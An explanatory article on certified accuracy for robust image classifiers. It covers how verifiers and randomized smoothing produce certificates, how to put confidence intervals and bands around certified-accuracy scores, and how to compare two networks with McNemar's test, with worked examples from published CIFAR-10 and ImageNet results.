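# Certified accuracy as a statistical estimate: from test-set scores to claims about risk in use

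## What a certified accuracy score estimates

Certified accuracy measures how well a machine-learning classifier withstands small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a mathematical proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size can change its answer. Researchers report it mostly for image classifiers, next to ordinary accuracy, and use it to rank training methods. Because each proof covers a single input, a score of 63% over 10,000 photographs is a sample proportion, like a poll result, and anyone relying on it needs to know what population the photographs represent.

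### Classifiers, perturbations and certificates

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a number for each label (a logit) and return the label with the largest logit. These networks can do well on ordinary test images and still fail on near-copies of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an adversary can usually find a change that is too small for a human to notice but makes the network mislabel the image.

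A guarantee against such changes has to specify which changes it covers. These make up the perturbation set, usually all changes whose norm (a measure of size) is at most a radius r. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a radius of 2/255 lets every pixel value change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so an adversary can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. In Cohen and colleagues' illustration, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Rotating a photograph or changing its lighting will usually fall outside both sets.

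A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every perturbation within radius r of one given input. That prediction can still be wrong, so certified accuracy requires a correct prediction as well as a proof.

A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. A sound verifier never issues a false certificate, though it may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always either certifies the input or finds a harmful perturbation. To do this, it must find the smallest margin, anywhere in the perturbation set, between the logit of the right label and the largest of the others, and check whether that minimum is positive. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case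 in reasonable time. Incomplete verifiers are used because they need less computation. An attack searches for a perturbation with a negative margin, but failing to find one does not prove that the input is robust.

### Two routes to a certificate

The first method pushes bounds through the network. Interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation, replaces each input value with a range and calculates the resulting range of every later value. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example of a small network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output and the final output both lie between 0 and 2. This proves that the output is not negative for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

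Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first minus the second. The true margin is always 0.5, because the two neurons are always equal. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, gives each a range from 0 to 1, and returns a margin between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower end is negative, so there is no certificate, although the input is robust. A complete verifier of the branch-and-bound type avoids this by splitting the problem into pieces. Where x is negative, both neurons are zero; where x is positive, both equal x and cancel. The margin is 0.5 on each piece, which gives the certificate. But a real network has thousands of neurons, and every further split can double the number of pieces, so in practice researchers stop the program after a time limit. The verifier is then no longer complete,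 and it leaves some inputs undecided, meaning that they are correctly classified and no attack has broken them, but they have no certificate. Certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, makes such proofs easier to obtain.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that returns the label the original network assigns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the network assigns this label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation of ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the new classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so their procedure picks the likely winning label from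 100 noisy copies, estimates a lower bound on p from 100,000 more, and abstains if the bound is not above one half. The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, and they set α to 0.001.

This procedure can also fail to certify robust inputs. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p stays slightly below 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed roughly 3.8σ. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be robust at any radius, but this procedure would still certify it only up to about 3.8σ.

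### From single certificates to a proportion

For a test input and a radius r, let Z(r) equal 1 if the classifier labels the input correctly and the verifier certifies it at radius r, and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy over n test inputs is the mean of these indicators:

Â(r) = (Z₁(r) + … + Zₙ(r)) / n.

If the inputs are independent draws from some sampling distribution, this mean estimates the population certified accuracy, A(r) = E[Z(r)], which is the probability that a fresh input from the same distribution is correctly classified and certified at radius r. The population certified risk, 1 − A(r), is the probability that a fresh input is misclassified or has no certificate at that radius.

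People usually care about a different quantity, adversarial risk, which is the probability that a fresh input is misclassified or can be made so by some perturbation within radius r. The true robust accuracy in the population, T(r), is one minus the adversarial risk. If the verifier is sound, every input with Z(r) = 1 is truly robust, so A(r) is at most T(r), and the population certified risk is an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

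A toy example with ten inputs shows how these differ. For each input, the table gives the true robust radius (the largest size up to which no perturbation changes the prediction), the smaller radius that a sound verifier certifies, and the outcome of one attack at r = 2.

| Input | Label correct? | True robust radius | Certified radius | Attack at r = 2 | Z(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.1 | 3.9 | fails | 1 |
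| 2 | yes | 4.4 | 3.0 | fails | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 3.8 | 2.6 | fails | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 3.5 | 2.2 | fails | 1 |
| 5 | yes | 3.0 | 2.1 | fails | 1 |
| 6 | yes | 2.7 | 1.6 | fails | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 2.3 | 1.1 | fails | 0 |
| 8 | yes | 1.8 | 0.9 | fails | 0 |
| 9 | yes | 1.2 | 0.7 | succeeds | 0 |
| 10 | no | 3.3 | 2.4 | not needed | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 9 out of 10. At r = 2, certified accuracy is 5 out of 10 (inputs 1 to 5). True robust accuracy is 7 out of 10, because inputs 6 and 7 are also robust, although the verifier could not prove it. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, is 8 out of 10, because the attack failed to find a harmful perturbation that exists for input 8. Input 10 has a certificate but counts toward none of these scores, because the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

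The same order holds on any sample, because a sound verifier can only undercount the robust inputs and an attack can only overcount them. Outside a toy example, an evaluator doesn't know the true radii. They would see only that inputs 6, 7 and 8 are undecided, and could not tell that one of them is vulnerable.

Certified accuracy depends on the radius and norm, and it has no meaning unless both are stated. At r = 1, the verifier certifies inputs 1 to 7, so the score is 70%. At r = 2.5, it certifies only three of them, so the score falls to 30%.

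### The verifier is part of the score

Running a complete verifier without a time limit on the same ten inputs raises certified accuracy from 50% to 70%, though the classifier is unchanged. Such jumps occur in published results. De Palma and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes an attack-based loss with an interval-bound loss. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the network's certified accuracy was 63.24% under branch-and-bound, 51.35% under verification that used less compute by taking the better of interval bounds and a linear-bound method called CROWN, and 0.00% under interval bounds alone.

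At radius 8/255, for another network trained with the same method, the corresponding figures were 35.44%, 34.64% and 34.64%. They are probably this close because interval bounds had a weight of 0.5 in this network's training loss, against 0.004 for the network at the smaller radius, so training had suited it to the crude verifier. The verifier's effect on the score therefore varies between networks, and no fixed correction can convert one verifier's score into another's.

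This dependence is most extreme for networks without certified training. Mao and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only on attacked images. At radius 2/255 it kept 72.41% accuracy under a strong attack, more than any of the certifiably trained networks in their comparison, yet they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero. They based that figure on the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. (If a quarter of all images were certifiable under that limit, ten random ones would all fail about once in eighteen tries, so the evidence supports a low share but not strictly zero.) The network's certified accuracy therefore does not indicate whether it is very robust or only moderately so.

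The time limit matters too, though often less than the kind of verifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that longer limits raised certified accuracy, mostly by a little. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced total verification time from about 1,311 hours to 208 and left the ranking of configurations nearly intact. Seconds are also a poor measure of computation because hardware differs. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 seconds per image, mostly on Nvidia Titan cards, while Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 on much newer H100 cards, so the shorter limit may well have allowed more computation.

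Z(r) depends on the classifier, the verifier and the time limit together, which the usual definitions partly obscure. Mao and colleagues, for example, call a classifier certifiably robust if it is robust and there exists a sound verifier that certifies it. Taken literally, this definition would make certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy, because a complete verifier with unlimited time certifies every robust input. The numbers in their tables, however, are what one named verifier achieved under one time limit.

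### Four gaps between the score and a claim about use

Someone who deploys a classifier wants to know D(r), its true robust accuracy on the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs it receives in use and their labels. They have only Â(r). Even if every certificate is true, Â(r) can differ from D(r) for four reasons.

1. Finite sampling. The test inputs are a sample, and another sample would have given another score. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet, a much larger collection, where each certificate took 110 seconds. For the same underlying proportion, chance error with 500 images is about four and a half times as large.

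2. Selection on the test set. If researchers try many configurations and keep the one with the best test score, they partly select for luck, and the winning score tends to exceed the winner's population certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues say that they tuned directly on their evaluation sets, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation data instead, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 came out worse for every training method they compared.

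3. Inputs that are robust but not certified. These are inputs 6 and 7 of the toy example. They make the score too pessimistic as an estimate of true robust accuracy, by an amount that only better verifiers or stronger attacks can narrow down.

4. A deployment distribution that differs from the test distribution. Mao and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits against 15 kinds of image corruption. Certified training greatly improved ordinary accuracy on some corruptions and badly damaged it on others, and the ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on corrupted images. They did not measure certified accuracy on the corrupted images, so the result bears only indirectly on D(r), but it gives no reason to expect a good score to carry over.

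With the radius left out, the gaps add up as

D − Â = (D − T) + (T − A) + (A − Â).

D − T is the effect of the change in distribution, T − A is the share of inputs that are robust but uncertified, and A − Â includes both sampling error and selection bias.

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for finite sampling. It is a range computed from the number of certified inputs and n, using a procedure whose range contains A in a share 1 − δ of all possible samples. This δ concerns the draw of test inputs and is separate from the α of randomized smoothing, which concerns the noise inside one certificate. The guarantee requires that the model was fixed before anyone looked at its test score, a condition that selection violates. The interval estimates A and does not measure T or D, however narrow it becomes. If the ten toy inputs grew to a million in the same proportions, the interval would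 narrow around 50%, but 70% of the inputs would be robust and the share in deployment would still be unknown.

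## Putting an interval around one score

A confidence interval for a certified accuracy score can be computed from just the number n of inputs tested and the number K that are correctly classified and certified at radius r, as long as K follows a binomial distribution. It does if the inputs are independent trials that all have the same probability of success, which here is the population certified accuracy A(r). The score K/n then has a standard deviation of √(A(1 − A)/n). When A is near one half, that is half a percentage point for 10,000 inputs and 2.2 points for 500.

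### When the count is binomial

The inputs must be independent draws from one distribution. Near-duplicate photographs, or several frames of one video, break this condition, and n then overstates how much information the test set holds. Fixed quotas per class also break it, but do less harm. The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so the class proportions can't vary by chance, and the score varies a little less than the binomial formula predicts. If a classifier had a certified accuracy of 80% on half of the classes and 40% on the rest, the usual 95% interval would be about a tenth wider than necessary, and therefore conservative.

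The evaluator must also have fixed the classifier before anyone saw its test score. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at three noise levels and certified the same 500 images with each. At ℓ2 radius 0.5 the three scores were 49%, 46% and 38%, and they used the first as their headline figure. An interval around the 49% that doesn't account for picking the highest score is too optimistic, though probably only slightly, because there were only three candidates and the highest score was three points above the next.

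The verifier and its settings also have to be chosen without using the test scores. An evaluator who keeps raising the time limit until the score passes 65% has used the test set to choose the limit. Inputs on which the verifier runs out of time have to count as zeros. If it certifies 245 of 500 images and times out on 60, the score is 49%, and leaving out the 60 would raise it to 56%.

Randomized smoothing adds its own noise, so an image near the borderline may receive a certificate in one run but not in the next. K is still binomial if the procedure draws fresh noise for each image, because each Z(r) is still an independent 0 or 1. A(r) is then a probability over both the image and the noise.

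### Three formulas

Textbooks usually teach the Wald interval, Â ± z√(Â(1 − Â)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It is easy to compute but can be unreliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. With n = 100, the nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% if it is 0.107. With a true proportion of 0.005, coverage rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and falls to 79.2% at n = 592. These jumps occur because K can take only whole values, while the normal curve behind the formula is smooth. A very good classifier would have a certified risk of around 0.005, so the formula is unreliable in the cases where a safety claim would be strongest.

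The Clopper–Pearson interval works from the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit L is the proportion at which a count of K or more would have probability δ/2, and its upper limit U is the proportion at which a count of K or less would have probability δ/2. Statistical software finds both as quantiles of the beta distribution:

L = B(δ/2; K, n − K + 1) and U = B(1 − δ/2; K + 1, n − K),

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta(a, b) distribution. If K = 0 the lower limit is 0, and if K = n the upper limit is 1. Coverage is never below 1 − δ, whatever the true proportion and however small the sample.

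Wilson's interval keeps the normal approximation but uses it more carefully. It collects every proportion p for which the observed score lies within z standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of from the score. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(K + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(Â(1 − Â) + z²/(4n)).

This interval is shorter than Clopper–Pearson and its average coverage is close to the nominal level, but its coverage can fall below 1 − δ for particular proportions. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for large n and a nominal 95%, coverage is lowest, at 83.8%, when the true proportion is about 0.18/n. When the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five, coverage in large samples stays above 93%.

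Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest formula:

Â ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The half-width depends only on n and δ, so an evaluator can calculate it before running the evaluation. The inequality requires independence but not identical distributions. It holds for the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a certified radius divided by the largest radius the procedure can certify. Because of this generality, the interval is 39% wider than the normal approximation when the score is 50% and about three times as wide when the score is 95%.

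Two worked cases show the size of the differences. In the first, a verifier certifies 6,441 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, slightly above the score De Palma and colleagues reported at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. The second uses Cohen and colleagues' score of 49% on 500 ImageNet images, or 245 certified images.

| 95% interval | 6,441 of 10,000 | 245 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 63.5% to 65.3% | 44.5% to 53.5% |
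| Wilson | 63.5% to 65.3% | 44.6% to 53.4% |
| Hoeffding | 63.1% to 65.8% | 42.9% to 55.1% |

The count of 245 is inferred from a rounded percentage. Any count from 243 to 247 would round to 49%, which could move either Clopper–Pearson limit by up to 0.4 points.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson's, or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer a simplified relative of Wilson's interval that, at the 95% level, amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. Their objection carries less weight for certified accuracy, because the extra width is only about a tenth of a point at each end with 500 inputs and disappears in rounding with 10,000. People compute certified accuracy because they want a guarantee, so it seems odd to accept approximate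 coverage in order to narrow the interval by so little. Clopper–Pearson is the sensible default for a published score. Wilson's interval is good for hand calculation and for small samples where average coverage is enough, and Hoeffding's is good for planning and for proofs that combine many bounds.

A claim that certified accuracy is *at least* some value needs only a lower limit, so all of δ can go to that side. For the ImageNet case, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit is 45.2%, compared with a lower limit of 44.5% for the two-sided interval. Brown and colleagues note that the skewness of the binomial distribution harms one-sided limits more than two-sided ones, which is another reason to use the exact method for one-sided limits.

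Cohen and colleagues use a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit inside each certificate, as the lower bound on the winning label's probability. The trials for that bound are the 100,000 noisy copies of one image, whereas the trials for the score are the 500 images. Drawing a million noisy copies of each image would sharpen the individual certificates but leave the interval around the 49% score about as wide.

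### No failures at all

Sometimes every test input is certified. The Wald interval then has zero width, which would mean that the risk is certainly zero. The exact calculation is short. If the population certified risk is q, then n independent inputs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit,

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. With 500 inputs and no failures, the risk could still be 0.6%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 299 inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. (These are one-sided limits. A two-sided interval reserves half of δ for the other end, so with no failures its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

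Zhang and Frank (2026) report a case of this kind in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, which adapts randomized smoothing to models that predict a number. In their main experiment, the model estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within some ℓ2 radius moves the estimate by more than 10 degrees. At the best noise level, their strongest method found a nonzero radius for all 100 test images. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on new images. Even this limit is slightly optimistic, because they chose the noise level by its results on the same 100 images.

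The rule also gives an upper limit when no images are certified. Mao and colleagues certified none of ten images for one network, so the 95% upper limit on its certified accuracy is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, assuming that the first ten images of the test set can be treated as a random sample. The shortcut 3/n would give 30%, which is too rough to use at such a small n.

### How many inputs to certify

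For a half-width h, the normal approximation requires

n = z²A(1 − A)/h².

The product A(1 − A) is largest when A is one half, so an evaluator who has no idea of the score should plan for a score of one half. A half-width of one point at 95% confidence then takes 9,604 inputs. If the score will be around 90%, about 3,500 are enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 whatever the score. The 10,000 images of CIFAR-10 therefore give a half-width of roughly one point. Halving it takes four times as many inputs, and no standard test set gives a half-width much below half a point.

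Whether certifying that many images is practical depends on the verifier. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the full test set if the images run one after another. At 110 seconds each, their 500 ImageNet images took about 15 hours per noise level. Reaching a half-width of one point would have taken 12 days, and certifying all 50,000 images on which researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers would have taken 64 days. With branch-and-bound verifiers, the hard inputs take up most of the time. If a verifier has a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and times out on 3,000 images, those images alone take 35 days of computing.

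### Certifying a subset

Evaluators therefore often certify only part of a test set. The formulas above still hold if the subset is random, or at least chosen by a rule unrelated to how hard each image is to certify. Running the verifier on the whole test set in parallel and scoring only the images finished by a deadline would violate this condition, because easily certified images tend to finish first. Stopping as soon as the score so far looks good would also violate it.

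A score on a subset of n images can estimate either the score that the same classifier and verifier would get on the full, fixed benchmark of N images or the population value A(r). For the full-benchmark score, the usual half-width must be multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), because the uncertainty shrinks to zero as the subset grows to cover the whole benchmark. This reduction does not apply to A(r), because the benchmark is itself only a sample.

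For a random 500 out of 50,000 ImageNet images, the factor is 0.995, so both targets have practically the same interval. The distinction matters when the subset is a large part of the list. For a random 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a score near 64%, the 95% half-width is 0.9 points for the full-benchmark score and 1.3 points for the population value. Certifying the other 5,000 images would reduce the half-width to zero for the benchmark score, but only to 0.9 points for the population value. The benchmark score is the relevant target for reproducing a published table, but a claim about fresh images concerns the population value and so needs an interval even when the score comes from the full test set.

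With smoothing, one way to get more precision from the same computing time is to use fewer noisy copies per image and more images. Cohen and colleagues report that a prediction from 10,000 copies takes 15 seconds. At that rate, the 15 hours needed for 500 ImageNet images would be enough for about 3,700, and the half-width would fall from 4.4 points to 1.6. The score would drop somewhat, because each certificate would require a slightly larger share of the copies to receive the winning label. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, the required share is about 97.9% of 100,000 copies, or 98.2% of 10,000. The trade is attractive at that radius but useless near the largest radius the procedure can certify, which shrinks from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

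Another way is to avoid spending time on images that have almost no chance of being certified. Cohen and colleagues' faster procedure, which predicts a label from 100 noisy copies without certifying anything, took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and was correct for about 65% of images. An image that fails this test has almost no chance of a certificate at radius 0.5. An evaluator could run the test on all 50,000 images in about two hours, certify a random 500 of those that pass, and multiply the certified share by the 65% that passed. If the true certified accuracy is near 49%, the half-width would be about 2.5 points. A plain random subset would need about 1,600 images and two days to match that. The method saves less time for classifiers with high ordinary accuracy, because fewer images drop out at the first step.

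### A band for the whole curve

Papers on smoothing usually plot certified accuracy against the radius, but an interval computed for one radius does not cover the whole curve. If a reader picks the most favourable radius after seeing the curve, the ordinary 95% interval at that radius no longer has 95% coverage.

The curve has a structure that solves this. Give each test input a single number R, equal to its certified radius if the classifier labels it correctly and to −1 if the label is wrong or the procedure abstains. An input counts as certified at radius r exactly when R ≥ r, so

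A(r) = P(R ≥ r) = 1 − P(R < r).

Certified accuracy as a function of radius is thus one minus the distribution function of R, and the plotted curve is one minus the empirical distribution function. A smoothing procedure returns R in a single run. For a verifier that tests one radius at a time, R can be the largest radius at which it succeeded, because a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller radius.

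The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest gap between an empirical distribution function and the true one, over all values at once. With the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, it reads

P(max over r of |Â(r) − A(r)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a band of half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) around the entire curve. At 95% confidence, the half-width is 6.1 points for n = 500 and 1.4 points for n = 10,000. This equals Hoeffding's half-width for a single radius, so an evaluator who planned to use Hoeffding's interval can cover all the other radii without widening it. The band is wider than an exact interval at one radius, and the difference grows as the score approaches 0 or 100%, because the exact interval narrows there while the band has the same width everywhere.

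Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.00 shows the difference. The scores are theirs, rounded to whole percentages, and the intervals are calculated from them with n = 500.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | 95% Wilson interval at this radius only | 95% band for all radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 39.7% to 48.4% | 37.9% to 50.1% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 29.0% to 37.2% | 26.9% to 39.1% |
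| 2.0 | 19% | 15.8% to 22.7% | 12.9% to 25.1% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% | 5.9% to 18.1% |

The band also lets a user choose an accuracy and find a radius at which the classifier reaches it. For a certified accuracy of at least 25%, the user can choose radius 1.0, where the lower edge is 26.9%, without further correction for having searched along the curve. If only lower limits are needed, the band can be narrower, with a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 5.5 points at n = 500.

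If a paper reports only a few radii, chosen in advance, a simpler method gives narrower intervals than the band. For m radii, the evaluator computes an exact interval at each, using δ/m in place of δ. All m intervals then contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With four radii and 500 inputs, the half-width is about 5.7 percentage points at a score of 49% and less than 4 at a score of 12%. At scores near 50%, the band becomes the better choice once there are more than about half a dozen radii.

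Each band covers the curve of a single classifier. A plot or table that shows the best noise level at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues' summary table does, mixes several distribution functions. Replacing δ with δ/3 covers the curves for all three noise levels at once and widens the band at n = 500 from 6.1 to 6.9 points. The wider band also covers whichever of the three classifiers looks best at a given radius, so choosing the best from a short list fixed in advance adds less than a point.

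### What recent papers report

Zhang and Frank report certified accuracy at five radii and plot the distribution of certified radii for three methods, in each case from 100 images, ten per digit. At radius 0.15, their strongest method scores 95% and the older method they compare it against scores 39%. The main text gives no interval for either score. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are 88.7% to 98.4% and 29.4% to 49.3%, so the ranking isn't in doubt, even without a paired test that uses the fact that both methods were tested on the same images. But two significant figures make the 95% look much more certain than it is, and a confidence band around any of the plotted curves would extend 13.6 points either way.

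Scores are commonly reported without intervals outside this field too. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a preprint that introduces a Python library for analysing test results, describes the dominant practice in language-model evaluation as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. The preprint reconstructs Wilson intervals for nine language models using only their reported accuracies and the number of test questions, 14,042. A reader can do the same with a certified accuracy if the paper states how many inputs the verifier was run on.

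## Comparing two certified models on the same test set

Mao and colleagues report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 of 64.41% for a network trained with MTL-IBP and 63.61% for one trained with SABR, which applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarially perturbed copy of the image. They ran the same verifier on both networks with the same 10,000 test images, so the gap of 0.80 points is 80 images. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on how many images the verifier certifies for only one of the two networks.

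### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The 95% Wilson intervals for the two scores run from 63.5% to 65.3% and from 62.7% to 64.5%. They overlap, which might suggest that the networks are indistinguishable. But the overlap rule is too strict even for scores from two separate test sets. Two intervals with half-widths of 0.94 points separate only when the scores differ by 1.88 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the correct 95% margin for the difference is √(0.94² + 0.94²), or 1.33 points. The gap of 0.80 is still inside that margin, with a p-value of 0.24. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two networks were equally good.)

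Both calculations assume independent samples. *Algorithm Comparison* (Raschka, 2018) likens the overlap check to a z-test for two proportions, which assumes that each model had its own test set. Here the networks share one, so if it contains many hard images, both scores fall and the difference changes little. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certifiably trained networks certified each CIFAR-10 image at this radius. All six certified 4,311 images, and none certified 2,350. If the networks had succeeded independently, the expected counts would have been 507 and 35.

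The unpaired test therefore overestimates the noise in the difference when two networks tend to fail on the same images. If they tended to fail on different images, it would underestimate the noise and produce too many false positives. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that the unpaired test had a high false-positive rate in certain situations and concluded that it "should never be used".

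### McNemar's test

The paired comparison sorts the n test images into four groups:

| | SABR certifies | SABR does not |
|---|---|---|
| **MTL-IBP certifies** | a | b |
| **MTL-IBP does not** | c | d |

"Certifies" here implies a correct label. The two scores are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n, so their difference is (b − c)/n. The images in groups a and d don't affect it.

Suppose the networks have the same population certified accuracy. An image that only one of them certifies is then equally likely to fall in b or c. Given m = b + c such images, b behaves like the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, with mean m/2 and standard deviation √m/2. Since b − c equals 2b − m, it has mean zero and standard deviation √m. This gives the test statistic

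z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

For the two CIFAR-10 networks, b − c is 80, so z exceeds 1.96 only if m is less than (80/1.96)², or about 1,666 images. The table gives the result for several possible values of m.

| Images only one network certifies (m) | Only MTL-IBP (b) | Only SABR (c) | p-value | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
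|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 440 | 360 | 0.005 | 0.25 to 1.35 |
| 1,200 | 640 | 560 | 0.02 | 0.12 to 1.48 |
| 1,666 | 873 | 793 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 1.60 |
| 2,400 | 1,240 | 1,160 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 1.76 |
| 4,608 | 2,344 | 2,264 | 0.24 | −0.53 to 2.13 |

The last row is what one would expect if the networks succeeded independently, and it reproduces the unpaired result.

The test also has an exact conditional version, which calculates the p-value from the binomial distribution, and a mid-p version, which does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) concludes that the mid-p version and the normal approximation above are better than the exact conditional version, which is too conservative. The choice matters little with hundreds of disagreements. A continuity correction, which brings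 the approximation close to the exact version, lowers the limit for m only from 1,666 to about 1,624.

The choice between the exact and mid-p versions can matter when disagreements are few, as when two good verifiers examine the same network. Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers at radius 2/255 and found 15 images that only one of them certified. A split of 12 to 3 would be significant under both versions (p = 0.035 exact, 0.021 mid-p), and a split of 11 to 4 under neither (0.12 and 0.08). Even a split of 15 to 0 would be a difference of only 0.15 points in certified accuracy, so a significant difference can be too small to matter.

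### The count that published tables omit

Mao and colleagues do not report m for the MTL-IBP and SABR pair, but their counts for all six networks narrow it down. An image on which any two of the six disagree must have between one and five certificates, and 3,339 images do. So m is at most 3,339, and the p-value at most 0.17. The same counts also give an average over the 15 possible pairs. An image with k certificates divides k(6 − k) of the pairs, which works out at 1,509 disagreements per pair. If MTL-IBP and SABR disagreed on that many, the p-value would be 0.04. That is too close to the threshold to settle anything, because this pair could easily be some way from the average. (The counts also imply 107 fewer certificates in total than the six published scores, so they can't come from exactly the same results.)

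Mao and colleagues released their trained networks, so anyone can find the true m by running the verifier again. By their timings, this takes about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network and 44 for the SABR network. A file of 10,000 zeros and ones for each network would make the rerun unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 trained networks in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, but with only their overall accuracies, so finding m for any two of them also requires rerunning the verifier. Publishing the per-image results, with the verifier's timeouts labelled, would take almost no effort and would let others run paired tests between any two networks, including ones from different papers.

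Without such files, researchers usually fall back on the unpaired test. Chandrahas used it to compare the nine language models mentioned earlier. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A paired test would probably have left fewer gaps non-significant, since some questions are hard for every model.

The correction matters for certified training too. Six methods make 15 pairs, and someone who checks all of them for a significant gap will often find one by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by 15 guards against this, but the gap of 80 images would then be significant only if m were below about 740.

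### One network or a training method

A significant McNemar result would show that this MTL-IBP network is better than this SABR network on new images of the same kind, but not that MTL-IBP is the better training method. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images, so another seed gives a different network with a different score. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when an algorithm can be run only once. When it can be run ten times, he prefers a test based on repeated training, partly because that test measures the variation from the choice of training data.

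Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main results, but also trained each method with three seeds. Over the three, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and SABR averaged 63.62%, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This gap of 0.38 points is less than half the gap between the two networks in the main table, because the MTL-IBP network there scored well above that method's average, while the SABR network was almost exactly average. With only three seeds per method, a t-test gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.4 to 1.1 points, so these runs don't establish that either method is better.

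If the true gap is 0.38 points and the standard deviations are as reported, detecting it with 80% probability would take ten or eleven seeds per method. Training and verifying that many networks on the hardware that Mao and colleagues used would take a single GPU about two months, most of it for verification. The computing time explains why papers rarely run this many seeds, but not why earlier papers, according to Mao and colleagues, ran three and published only the best result. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which would add about 0.3 points to the reported score of a method as variable as MTL-IBP.

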